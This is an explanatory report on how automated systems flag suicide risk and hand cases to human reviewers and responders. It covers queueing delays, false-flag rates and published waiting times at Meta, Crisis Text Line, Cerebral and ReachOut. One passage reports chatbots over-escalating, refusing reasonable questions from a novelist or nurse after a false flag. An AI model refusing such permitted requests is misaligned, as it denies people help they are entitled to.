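# What automated systems do between flagging a danger and a human taking over

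## From the flag to the responder: the steps and what makes them slow

Many organisations use software to look for danger, such as signs of suicidal intent in messages, changes in a hospital patient's vital signs, or road conditions that an automated car can't handle. When the software finds something, it raises a flag, which is a signal that a message, person or situation may be dangerous. A flag does little until a person acts on it. On many platforms, a reviewer first checks the flag and decides whether it goes further. Then a responder, such as a counsellor, nurse, driver, parent or police officer, has to deal with the danger itself.

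The handoff gap is the time between the flag and a responder taking over. It may last seconds or hours, and sometimes no responder ever comes. The software keeps running during the gap, and what it does then is called its interim behaviour. Its fallback is what it does if nobody takes over in time.

### One night in Firozabad

Late on 10 November 2025, a 22-year-old man in Firozabad, a city in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, posted an Instagram video that appeared to show him attempting suicide. Automated systems at Meta, which owns Instagram, flagged it. Srivastava (2026) describes what followed in *Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man*. Meta's staff review flagged posts before the company passes them on. At 11:48 pm, minutes after the upload, the state police's Social Media Centre in Lucknow received an email with a link to the video. The local station got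 a call, and officers there took less than five minutes to trace the man to a house two kilometres away. They found him alive, with his parents unaware that anything was wrong.

Each step in such a chain has its own latency, the time that the step takes, and the person in danger waits for the sum:

*total latency = detection + queueing + review + notification + arrival*

Detection runs from the alarming message to the flag. It comes before the handoff gap, but the person waits through it too. The designer controls most of it, for instance by choosing how often the software scans new messages. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, timed a system at a US telehealth company and found that most of the remaining delay came before any human had a flag to read. Faster scanning doesn't help, though, if no single message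 is alarming. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes signals that are subtle and spread across many messages, so a flag can come long after the first hint.

Queueing is the time a flag waits before a reviewer opens it, and review is the time the reviewer needs to decide. The designer influences both through the number of staff, the order of the queue and the information on the reviewer's screen. Notification lasts from the decision until the responder knows about it, which may be well after the message is sent, for example if an email goes out at 11:48 pm and nobody is watching the inbox.

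The remaining step, arrival, depends on distance and traffic, but also on how much information the notification contains, which the designer can partly control. In October 2025 Meta alerted the same police force to a 19-year-old in Unnao district. An officer reached the village within 16 minutes, but the notification gave only a vague location, and the young man's phone number was registered to someone else. The officer had to show the video to villagers until the village head helped find the house.

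Other cases from Uttar Pradesh went faster. Luthra (2024), in *Meta AI Helps UP Police Save 22-Year-Old Woman From Dying By Suicide*, reports a post at 12:11 pm and the arrival of police at the house at 12:15. NDTV (2026), an Indian broadcaster, reported that officers reached a man in Meerut within eight minutes in June 2026. These times come from the police, who have good reason to publicise rescues, so they are better evidence of how fast the process can be than of how fast it usually is. The police credited the scheme with preventing 1,597 suicides between January 2023 and November 2025, and with saving 3,011 lives by the end of May 2026. If both totals are right, nearly half of the 3,011 fall in the final six months, which suggests either a steep rise in alerts or a change in how the police count. Meta doesn't publish error rates for these alerts by country or state, although its *Alerting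 Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports over 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in the previous year.

### Why most flags are false

Flags wait longer when there are more of them, and even good software produces mostly false flags when it looks for something rare.

Two measures describe the software. Sensitivity is the share of true crises that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it leaves alone. A reviewer with a flag on the screen wants to know something else, namely how likely this flag is to be true. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that turn out to be true, and it also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly dangerous:

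*positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]*

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 0.5%, or 500, are true crises. Software with 98% sensitivity flags 490 of these and misses 10. If its specificity is 97%, it also wrongly flags 3% of the 99,500 harmless messages, or 2,985. Reviewers therefore receive 3,475 flags a day, of which about 14% are true.

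On a general-purpose chatbot, a smaller share of flags is true. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, fewer than 2 in 100 flags from the same software would be true. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may pick out more healthy people than sick ones, and accepts some false flags to find a useful share of the real cases.

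The base rate also explains why published accuracy figures can mislead. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports that 98% of a health chatbot's crisis flags were correct. But 104 of the 178 test sentences were crises, a base rate of 58%. The software flagged 83% of the crises and correctly left 97% of the other sentences unflagged. If the service in the example used this software, only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

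One remedy is to raise the base rate before the main detector runs. Swaminathan and colleagues did this by filtering messages with a list of crisis terms. Of 102,471 messages, 0.55% were true crises, almost exactly the rate in the example. The filter removed about 90% of the messages, and 5.4% of the remaining 9,795 were crises. A statistical model with 97% specificity then checked those, and 66% of its flags were true. The two stages together wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of harmless messages, so the 97% figure understates the specificity of the whole system. But a crisis message that contains none of the listed terms never reaches the model, and this happened with four of the 17 crises the system missed.

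The other lever is the escalation threshold, the level of evidence at which a case passes to the next person. Suppose the service in the example raises its threshold, increasing specificity to 99% but reducing sensitivity to 90%. Daily flags drop from 3,475 to 1,445, and nearly a third are now correct, but the software misses 50 crises a day instead of 10. Each handoff can have its own threshold. When Meta's software flags a teenager's chat with its assistant, Meta AI, a reviewer decides whether to alert a supervising parent. Meta has set this second threshold low, so the parent gets the alert even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous.

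### How a queue forms

Suppose a review takes five minutes on average. Then 3,475 flags a day make 17,375 minutes of work, enough to keep about 12.07 people busy around the clock. Twelve reviewers will slowly fall behind, but thirteen can keep up, with a utilisation (the share of their time spent working on cases) of 93%.

One might expect 13 reviewers to leave no queue at all, since they have more capacity than work. But flags don't arrive one at a time at even intervals. They come in bursts, and nobody can store the idle minutes of a quiet spell for use in the next burst. The standard tool here is the Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers developed to plan switchboards. It takes the arrival rate, the average handling time and the number of staff, and gives the probability that a new case finds everybody busy. The mean wait follows from that:

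*mean wait = probability of waiting × average review time / (number of reviewers − average number busy)*

With 13 reviewers, the probability of waiting is 72%, so the mean wait is 0.72 × 5 / 0.93, or about 3.9 minutes. The 0.93 is the spare capacity, which is so small that each additional reviewer shortens the wait a lot.

| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Flags that have to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
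| 12 | over 100% | all, eventually | grows without limit |
| 13 | 93% | 72% | 3.9 minutes |
| 14 | 86% | 50% | 1.3 minutes |
| 15 | 80% | 33% | 34 seconds |
| 16 | 75% | 21% | 16 seconds |

Increasing the number of reviewers on duty from 13 to 16 cuts the mean wait to about a fourteenth of what it was. The extra three look like waste to a manager, however, because 16 reviewers spend a quarter of their time without a case. Seats are also expensive, since filling even 13 day and night takes 39 eight-hour shifts a day, or around 55 employees on five-day weeks, not counting cover for sick leave.

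A large platform can keep waits short while its staff stay busy, but a small crisis line has to choose between idle staff and long waits. *Queueing Models of Call Centers* (Koole and Mandelbaum, 2002) describes a rule of thumb that the number of spare staff should grow with the square root of the workload. If the example service had ten times the volume, about 133 reviewers would keep waits to a few seconds while being busy 91% of the time.

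The formula assumes that flags arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution. Real services break these assumptions, and Koole and Mandelbaum warn that the results can then be highly inaccurate. To correct for uneven handling times, they multiply the mean wait by (1 + C²)/2, where C is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their mean. If every review took exactly five minutes, the wait with 13 reviewers would halve. If most flags took a moment and a few took an hour, so that C was 2, the wait would rise to almost ten minutes. Flagged messages probably look more like this second case. Demand also varies over the day. The head of the Social Media Centre in Lucknow told Srivastava that most alerts come late at night, when a rota built on the daily average would have too few people.

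A surge in flags can overload the reviewers. If volume doubles while 13 reviewers are on duty, about 290 flags arrive each hour and the reviewers can clear 156, so the queue grows by some 130 cases an hour. In a call centre, the queue would eventually stop growing because callers would hang up. Flags stay in the queue until someone reviews them, and the person behind a flag may not know that there is a queue. After little more than an hour of doubled volume, a new flag would face a wait of an hour, so the reviewers could no longer meet a target such as OpenAI's, to review serious cases within an hour. Once volume returns to normal, they can clear only about 11 extra cases an hour, so the backlog from a single bad hour takes half a day to clear.

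Alarm fatigue and automation bias affect reviewers' work throughout the handoff gap, although the account so far assumes that they handle every case identically. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action, and a reviewer who dismisses six flags in seven has many chances to develop it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement, or the absence of an alert, despite other evidence. The ten crises a day without a flag may therefore be missed a second time, because someone who happens to see one of those messages may take the missing flag as a sign that it is harmless.

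### What priority ordering changes

If there aren't enough reviewers, software can put the worst cases first. Suppose it marks a fifth of the flags in the example as urgent, and each of the 13 reviewers finishes the current case before taking an urgent one, if there is any. Urgent flags then wait about 20 seconds on average and the others about 4.7 minutes. The average over all flags is still 3.9 minutes, because the urgent cases wait less only by making the others wait longer.

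Moving urgent cases to the front of the queue can shorten their wait considerably when responders are busy. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), Thompson, Levine and colleagues modelled software that does this with suspicious scans on a radiologist's list. The team works at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such software. They assumed one radiologist, ten minutes per scan and disease in 10% of scans. The software saved patients with the disease about 2 minutes when the radiologist was busy 30% of the time, and about an hour when the radiologist was busy 80% of the time.

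Real hospital data fit the same pattern. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared 11,252 scans from before and after one hospital introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the mean time from a scan that showed a clot to the first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. At nights and weekends, when scans arrived more slowly, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance. Other changes at the hospital could have affected these results, and the researchers discarded about a third of the original scans because hand-entered times put the report before the scan. Still, a simulation based on the hospital's own workload predicted savings close to those observed, at 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 at nights and weekends. In the same simulation, the software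 saved almost no time when a fourth radiologist was on duty. The benefit also nearly disappeared when the software flagged too many scans, because marking every scan urgent leaves the reading order unchanged.

Priority ordering does not help cases that the software misses, and may harm them. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) points out that these cases fall behind every flagged case, as do patients with an urgent condition that no software in the hospital looks for. An equivalent on a message service might be someone who reports violence at home to a system built to detect suicidal language. If doubled volume overloaded the system in the example, urgent flags would still wait under 40 seconds, while the entire backlog would build up among the other cases. That is a good outcome only if the software has ranked the cases correctly.

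### What the system does in the meantime

While the flag is on its way, the system has roughly five options, and it can combine some of them.

While a flag waits for human review, the system can carry on as before. The post stays up, or the chatbot answers the next message as usual. This does no harm if the flag is false, but if someone is in danger, they are treated like any other user until a person reviews the flag.

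The system can try to keep the person engaged. Human helpers do this in a warm handoff, where the first helper stays until the next has taken over. Meta's content policy, *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders*, applies the idea to live video. When someone threatens suicide on a livestream, Meta follows expert advice and leaves the stream running for as long as possible, because a friend or relative may be watching and can call for help. It cuts the stream when the threat turns into an attempt, to protect the viewers. Engaging someone after a false flag does little harm, perhaps leading to some awkward questions after a dark joke. If the danger is real, the person may mistake the conversation for the help that hasn't come yet.

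A third option is for the system to restrict the conversation, either by refusing certain requests or by switching to a more cautious model, as OpenAI does with some sensitive chats. When the flag is false, a novelist or nurse with a reasonable question gets a refusal. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) calls this over-escalation, meaning a reply with more urgency or restriction than the message warrants. When the flag is correct, restriction can be necessary, but someone who has just confided in a chatbot may take a sudden change of tone as rejection and leave.

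Some machines, such as automated cars, can stop safely when no human takes over. The car first issues a takeover request, which signals that the driver must resume control. If nobody does, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping or pulling over by itself. A needless stop is a hazard to the traffic behind, and even a necessary one may leave the passengers in a bad location. It's hard to find an equivalent for a conversation. If a chatbot ends a chat with someone who may be in danger, that person is left alone, which is why Meta has been using clinicians' feedback to keep Meta AI from shutting such conversations down too abruptly.

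Finally, the system can alert someone without waiting for review, which removes the delay from queueing and review. In the example, with 13 reviewers, this saves about nine minutes per true crisis but produces six false alerts for every true one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who receives the alert, since a false alarm matters less if it leads a friend to send a worried text message than if it brings police to the door. In Kanpur Dehat, also in Uttar Pradesh, officers went door to door with a student's photograph, afraid they were already too late, and then learned from her that she had posted her video to get views. They still spent over an hour counselling her. Meta has people review cases before it sends such alerts, so review evidently doesn't prevent all false alarms. Even a true alert can do harm if it goes to the wrong person, such as a parent who is the source of the danger.

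Designers of ordinary office software have a simple fallback for when nobody answers. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and AI agents, lets an agent attach a default answer to a question and use it if the human doesn't reply within a set time. In its example, it is unclear whether a customer wants to cancel one order or two, and a wrong guess is easy to correct.

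The default needs more thought when a person is in danger. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), a paper on AI characters that maintain a relationship with their users, lists what a larger live study would have to settle beforehand: what triggers the protocol, what the user sees, who is on duty and how quickly people can expect an answer. If the route to a human fails, the system should give a reply that people have approved in advance, pause its own scheduled messages where appropriate and record the failure for a human to review. It must not claim to have contacted help. No user triggered the protocol during the reported work, so nobody yet knows how well it would work.

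## Automated triage of crisis messages: three services that measured the wait

A crisis service that answers messages in order of arrival can leave someone in immediate danger waiting behind twenty people with less urgent problems. Triage software gives each new message a score or label for urgency and moves the most urgent to the top of the staff's list.

Three services have published waiting times from live use: an American text line, an American telehealth company and an Australian youth forum. Their figures date from 2012 to 2022, and the software was simple by today's standards. Newer research has mostly measured how well software detects danger, so these older results are still the main evidence on waiting. The services measured the wait between different points, so 25 seconds at one and 29 minutes at another can't be compared directly.

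### Crisis Text Line

People in the United States can text Crisis Text Line at any hour. A volunteer with about 30 hours of training replies, and paid supervisors watch the conversations. The service's founder, Nancy Lublin, said in an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020) that an algorithm ranks texters by severity before any human is involved. The texter first gets an automated message and then describes the problem in a few texts, which the algorithm uses to set the texter's place in the queue.

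The first version, from 2013, searched for 50 words that the staff had picked largely by instinct. Any match moved the texter to the top of the queue, highlighted in orange. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017), this wasn't good enough. The message "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" went to the top because it contained "suicidal", while people who described what they were about to do in words not on the list weren't moved up.

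The replacement learned from past conversations. Counsellors fill in a survey after each one, which records whether the texter was at high risk. The developers took the opening messages and measured how strongly each word or phrase went together with high risk, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

*PMI = log [P(phrase and high risk) / (P(phrase) × P(high risk))]*

If a phrase is no more common in high-risk conversations than in others, the ratio inside the brackets is 1 and the PMI is zero. If 2% of all conversations are high-risk but 20% of those containing a certain phrase are, the ratio is 10. The software can therefore learn that someone who mentions a friend's suicide and wants to talk about it is usually grieving and not in immediate danger.

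On 45,000 new conversations, this version raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and missed 13% fewer high-risk texters. The second improvement is modest, since this version still missed 87 high-risk texters for every 100 the list missed. Crisis Text Line also reports an accuracy of 90.2%, which is hard to interpret without knowing what share of conversations were high-risk. If one in ten was, software that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate.

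A later version, which used neural networks, identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*. The rest, about one in seven, waited with everybody else. The system read only the opening messages, so it did not prioritize someone who first wrote about a quarrel at home and mentioned a suicide plan later.

Crisis Text Line wrote in January 2020 that high-risk texters reached a counsellor within 25 seconds on average. *Detecting Crisis* puts the share served in under five minutes at 94%. Swaminathan and colleagues quote a third, undated result, in which machine learning cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3 and the 75th percentile from 35 minutes to 11.

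These figures can't all describe the same thing. If half of the high-risk texters wait at least three minutes, the average wait is at least 90 seconds, even if the other half get an instant reply. The 25-second average must therefore cover a different period or use a different definition of "high risk" or of the wait. It is also barely consistent with the 94% answered within five minutes. The other 6% add at least 18 seconds to the average, so the 94% would have to get an answer in about seven seconds on average.

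Crisis Text Line doesn't say whether its average wait covers all high-risk texters or only those the software flagged. An average of only the flagged texters would leave out the high-risk texters the software missed, who are the most likely to have waited a long time.

*Everybody Hurts 2020*, a report by the organisation, states that high-risk texters waited only 39 seconds on average during the 48 hours around the 2016 US election, when volume was four times the usual level. That is plausible if the urgent group was small, but the report doesn't give the wait for other texters. The report attributes the short wait to machine learning. However, the organisation first described its learned model in July 2017, so the old word list may have still been sorting the queue during the election.

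Nearly all of this comes from the organisation itself, which gives no sample sizes or methods for the waiting times. One strength is that it measures the wait until a trained person starts to help, which is when the handoff gap ends for the texter. The other two services published far more detail but timed different events.

There seem to be no newer waiting times. Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends* reports over 1.5 million contacts in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and mentions new language models but gives no waiting times. *Text Psychometrics* (2026) concerns a later decision, whether to call the emergency services. Its model, trained on the line's conversations, separates those in which supervisors made that call from those in which the texter had suicidal thoughts but no plan. Such a model might alert a supervisor sooner, but only after the texter has reached a counsellor.

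### Cerebral

Swaminathan and colleagues studied Cerebral, a telehealth company whose patients can message their care team about anything, including appointments and medication, so crisis messages are mixed in with routine requests. The company's software, CMD-1, works in two stages. The first is a filter that uses a list of 275 words and phrases. The second is a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up a weight for each informative word or phrase and converts the total into a probability. Flagged messages appear in a chat channel, where crisis specialists read them and press a button to mark each flag as appropriate or inappropriate.

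To set the escalation threshold, the developers asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false flags they would review to avoid missing one crisis. The group settled on 20. If *p* is the probability that a message is a crisis, a flag is worth raising when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of a false flag:

*20 × p > 1 × (1 − p), which gives p > 1/21, or about 0.048*

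This holds if the software's probabilities are accurate. The developers searched their own data for the threshold with the lowest weighted error and arrived at a lower one, 0.01. In October 2022 the system's sensitivity was 97.5%, and 66% of its flags were correct, with daily figures ranging from 48% to 85%.

The reported sensitivity may be too high because of how the team counted misses. A crisis that the software didn't flag was recorded only if other staff noticed it and passed it on, so a crisis that everybody overlooked counted as a harmless message. Automation bias among the staff would make this worse. The paper also gives the number of crises that never got past the word filter as four in one place and 28 in another. With 28, the sensitivity would be about 93%.

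The timing data are unusually good, since they split the wait into steps:

| Step | Daily median, October 2022 |
|---|---|
| From the patient's message to the flag | 8 to 11 minutes |
| From the flag to the specialist's decision | 0 to 1 minute |
| From the patient's message to the decision | 8 to 13 minutes |

The software caused almost the whole wait, mainly because the script ran only once every ten minutes. A message that arrives at a random moment waits five minutes on average for the next run, and the waits for the middle half of messages should fall within a five-minute range. Swaminathan and colleagues report a range of 5.1 minutes, so the schedule explains the spread very well. The other three to six minutes of delay must come from something that took about equally long every time, perhaps the transfer of messages from the patient record. Running the script every minute would have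 saved about four and a half minutes per message, while extra specialists could have saved one minute at most.

The paper compares a wait of 8 to 13 minutes with the system to one of over 9 hours before it existed. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, reported a fall from 10 hours to under 10 minutes. This comparison has several problems.

The 9-hour figure is an average, while the 8 to 13 minutes are medians. A few very long waits raise an average but hardly affect a median. Suppose staff answered 60 of every 100 messages after 10 minutes and the other 40, sent at night or on a Sunday, after 22.5 hours. The average wait would be about 9 hours and the median 10 minutes. Cerebral's old waits probably didn't look like that, but the published average doesn't rule it out.

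The two numbers also cover different messages. The earlier figure comes from an unpublished internal analysis of chat messages in general, some of which, like a question about an appointment, can wait until the next day. Staff may well have spotted some of the crises sooner. The later figure measures only the time until a specialist presses the button, before anyone has contacted the patient. In a blog post about a week-long pilot, Cerebral wrote that specialists responded to patients in under 9 minutes on average. It also wrote that the crisis team contacts the patient after the alert, a step the published study didn't time.

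A better comparison would use the crises that the software missed in the same month, at least 17 of which staff found by the same route they had used before. The time those messages waited would show how the old process handled real crises, but the paper doesn't report it. The software very likely saved some patients hours, because it scanned for crises around the clock in a chat that nobody ran as a crisis line, but the evidence doesn't support a sixtyfold reduction for the typical crisis message.

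### ReachOut.com

ReachOut.com, an Australian mental health service, runs a forum where people aged 14 to 25 support each other. Staff and trained young volunteers moderate it. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) evaluates software that gives every new message one of four labels. Moderators can leave green messages to the community. Amber messages need a moderator if no other member replies, red ones need a reply as soon as possible, and "crisis" means the writer or someone they know is at risk of harm. A sidebar lists the amber, red and crisis messages that no moderator has answered yet.

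The study covers three periods: four years before the launch, almost four months in which moderators had the sidebar but no guidance on using it, and almost eleven months after a training session. Milne and colleagues also ran the software over the old messages, which moderators had answered without seeing any labels. "Crisis" therefore means the same thing before and after the launch, so the comparison is much fairer than Cerebral's. The labels are imperfect, though. On a test set labelled by people, the software's F-measure, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value weighted toward the lower of the two, was 84% for picking out messages that needed a moderator's attention but only 60% for separating the urgent ones from the rest.

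These are the median times to a moderator's first reply:

| Label | Before launch | After launch | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 2 h 23 min | 47 min | 29 min |
| Red | 2 h 10 min | 42 min | 26 min |
| Amber | 2 h 9 min | 33 min | 30 min |
| Green | 38 min | 22 min | 33 min |

The wait for crisis messages fell by 80%. But according to the study's abstract, the triage system did not contribute significantly to that fall once the analysis accounted for how busy the forum and its moderators were. The strongest predictor of a fast reply was the number of moderators active when the message appeared.

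Both findings can be true. The medians compare two periods, with everything that changed between them, while the regression compares messages from different periods that had similar numbers of moderators online. For example, if a crisis message waits two hours with one moderator online and half an hour with four, regardless of the software, then new volunteers who raise the usual number from one to four would cut the median wait by 75%, even though the software had no effect. ReachOut.com did get an influx of new volunteers when the training took place.

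But the regression may also underestimate the software's effect. If the sidebar made moderating more engaging, moderators may have spent more time on the forum, and the analysis would attribute that benefit to the number of moderators. That number also isn't independent of the outcome, since a message can't get a fast reply unless a moderator is active at the time. Milne and colleagues acknowledge both problems and think they may have underestimated the effect.

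The body of the paper doesn't match its abstract. In the results, the period in which a message appeared significantly affected the wait for crisis messages, about half as strongly as the number of active moderators did (standardised coefficients of −0.17 and −0.34). The discussion lists triage or the training as a significant predictor of faster replies for all four labels. This suggests that staffing mattered more and that the software and training together probably helped.

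The order of events supports this. Most of the fall, from 2 hours 23 minutes to 47 minutes, happened before the new volunteers joined. But moderators answered only 30 crisis messages in that short middle period, and the difference narrowly missed the study's strict significance level. After the training, replies to red messages got faster while replies to green ones got slower. Extra moderators alone should have sped up both, so this looks like the reordering that triage is meant to produce. It isn't conclusive, because moderators also began to answer twice as large a share of the green messages, and late replies to messages that would once have gone unanswered raise the median.

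Many crisis messages never got a reply from a moderator, which the medians don't show. Moderators replied to 81% of crisis messages before the launch and 82% after the training, so the software made replies faster but hardly more common. The 29-minute figure covers only the messages that moderators answered. Trainee moderators or ordinary members may have helped with some of the others, but the study didn't count their replies. On a forum, other members can offer some support during the handoff gap, which isn't possible in a private chat.

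Between the launch and the training, moderators answered 66% of red messages, down from 76% before the launch. The researchers suspect that this was because the system was unfamiliar. They also worried that moderators who rely on the sidebar might stop looking elsewhere and overlook a crisis with a green label. To reduce this risk, they tuned the software to err toward false flags rather than misses and let ordinary members add urgent messages to the list.

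### Newer systems

Much recent work tests software on stored conversations, so it can't show whether the software shortens the wait. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) used 3,309 chats from Sahar, an Israeli crisis service. All involved suicidal thoughts, and in 312 the staff had judged the danger imminent and brought in the police or the online child protection bureau. The software had to tell these 312 from the rest by counting expressions from lists that represent psychological theories of suicide.

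The system flagged 49% of the imminent cases, and 47% of its flags were correct. Given one imminent chat and one other, it would rank the imminent one higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That is a weak basis for ordering a queue, but the task is harder than Cerebral's because every chat here contained an explicit mention of suicide. Almost any such mention stands out among the questions about appointments that Cerebral receives.

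*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher score at krisenchat, a German service for young people. The neural network tested there reached 89% on the same ranking measure, averaged over three categories. One category was chats with no sign of suicidal thoughts, which are the easiest to recognise, so the higher score doesn't show that this system is better.

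The Israeli model also learned from the hotline's own decisions. Its strongest signal was talk of a specific plan, which also leads volunteers to consult a supervisor under the hotline's rules. Levi-Belz and colleagues point out that the software may therefore partly have learned to predict what staff would do anyway. More usefully, they found that some signals, such as references to self-harm, became informative only towards the middle of a chat, so a system that ranks people once, on their opening messages, can't use them.

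*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) is the closest successor to the Cerebral study. It concerns Sona, a mental health chatbot whose alerts go to human clinicians. Most alerts came from a standard questionnaire item on suicidal thoughts. For the rest, a large language model read each transcript after the conversation ended, so even a plain statement of intent in the chat did not alert clinicians while the person was still chatting. In the study's second phase, in July 2026, 172 of 650 participants triggered at least one alert. The median time from an alert to the first attempt at contact was 7 minutes, but the researchers could calculate this time for only 91 of 284 alerts.

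Unlike Cerebral's study, this one tracked what happened next. Clinicians phoned, texted and emailed, and reached 73 of the 172 people. The handoff was never completed for the other 99, however quickly a clinician had first called. One participant set off an alert at the start and didn't respond to repeated calls, emails and texts. A month later they triggered another, answered by text, and described current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The clinician then arranged for someone to check on the participant in person.

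Of the 99 people whom clinicians couldn't reach, 55 had more conversations with Sona after the day of their first alert, 546 in total. Glasner and colleagues suggest that the chatbot itself might prompt such people or ask them safety questions, though this would need testing first.

None of these studies measured whether people fared better. Milne and colleagues didn't survey forum members about their well-being, and Swaminathan and colleagues left effects on hospital visits to future work. The Israeli and German models never ran in a live queue, and Glasner and colleagues had no comparison group. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* (2026), a review, found the same gap in studies of software for sorting survivors' posts, which rarely showed the software working in a staffed service or checked what happened to the survivors.

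Faster help probably prevents some harm, since a suicidal crisis can pass or escalate within hours. But the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to large, depending on how many people would have come to harm during the minutes saved. A service with enough cases could estimate it by following up people who scored just above and just below the escalation threshold and comparing their outcomes. The two groups would have nearly the same risk, but only those above the threshold would have skipped the queue.

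## What crisis lines do when someone is in immediate danger

Triage software can connect a suicidal person to a counsellor sooner, but the counsellor can't physically intervene by phone or online. If talking doesn't reduce the danger, the counsellor has to find someone who can go to the person. The handoff gap is then between the counsellor and the emergency services, and the person is in contact with the counsellor while waiting for help.

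### The ladder of questions

Counsellors at Crisis Text Line ask every texter about thoughts of suicide. If the answer is yes, they ask whether the texter has a plan, then whether the means are within reach, and then whether the texter intends to act within the next 24 to 48 hours. A texter who answers yes to all four questions is at imminent risk.

The counsellor then tries to agree on a safety plan with the texter for getting through the next hours. The texter might put whatever they planned to use in another room or choose a trusted person to contact. The counsellor also brings in a supervisor from the clinical staff. If the supervisor believes that the texter will otherwise go through with the suicide plan, the last step is emergency dispatch of police or medical services, which Crisis Text Line calls an active rescue. The supervisor uses the texter's phone number and carrier to reach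 the local centre for 911, the US emergency number, while the counsellor keeps texting.

In a report on its first ten years, Crisis Text Line states that about 20% of conversations involve some suicidal thoughts and 3% involve imminent risk. Counsellors de-escalate 69% of the imminent-risk cases during the conversation. Out of 1,000 conversations, about 30 involve imminent risk. Counsellors de-escalate about 21 of these and the other nine end in a request for emergency services, which is consistent with the organisation's statement that 99% of conversations end without dispatch.

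An older page from the organisation gives inconsistent dispatch rates of 0.82% of conversations and 40% of the 1% at imminent risk, which would be 0.4% of conversations. A more serious limit is that "de-escalated" describes only how a conversation ended. The ten-year report doesn't include how many of these texters later attempted suicide.

### The policy of the 988 Lifeline

Anyone in the United States can call or text 988 to reach the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of over 200 independent centres. All of them must follow the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). The policy was due for review in May 2026, but the Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page still lists the 2024 version.

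The *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* requires asking in every conversation whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Its supplemental guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages, because someone who has already acted may need help before the conversation can go on. A yes to the first question leads to a fuller assessment of the person's desire to die, intent, capability and "buffers" (whatever protects them).

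Risk is imminent if the person is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves in the very near future unless someone acts. Unlike Crisis Text Line, the Lifeline doesn't put a number of hours on this. The counsellor then has three duties, in this order:

1. Active engagement means deliberately building enough of a connection that the person takes part in keeping themselves safe.
2. The least invasive intervention is the mildest step that will secure the person's safety. A safety plan or a lift to hospital from a relative comes before a call to 911.
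3. Dispatch without consent is the last resort. The counsellor must request it if the person still can't or won't act to stay safe, or if an attempt is already in progress.

A supervisor has to be available at all hours, and ideally approves any dispatch beforehand. Afterwards, the staff involved review the decision with a supervisor, ideally within 72 hours, and ask whether something less invasive would have worked.

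After asking 911 for help, the centre must confirm that the responders reached the person. One recommended way is a warm handoff, in which the counsellor stays on the line until they can tell that help has arrived. If the responders didn't reach the person, the centre needs a fallback, such as calling the person back, asking a relative or therapist to check on them, or asking the police to keep trying. At the end of a conversation, counsellors also offer follow-up contact if it is needed.

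These rules grew out of earlier failures. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) describes a study in which researchers listened to calls at 13 US crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. They heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services to six of the callers and stayed on the line with three until help arrived. Eight other callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor did not try to start a rescue. In a 2012 study of eight centres, emergency services went to 77% of callers with an attempt in progress. Counsellors in the later study filled in forms about their own calls, which may have made their practice look better, but the difference is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

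### How long people wait, and how often help is sent

GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the Lifeline's answer times from July 2022 to September 2025:

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait, lowest and highest month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
| Share answered | 83% in the first month, 90% in the last | 82% to 100% | 70% to 99% |
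| Wait before transfer to a national backup centre | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Texts and chats take longer to handle than calls, and fewer local centres answer them around the clock. In the worst month, the average wait for texts was more than twice the transfer limit, so the backup centres were probably overloaded too.

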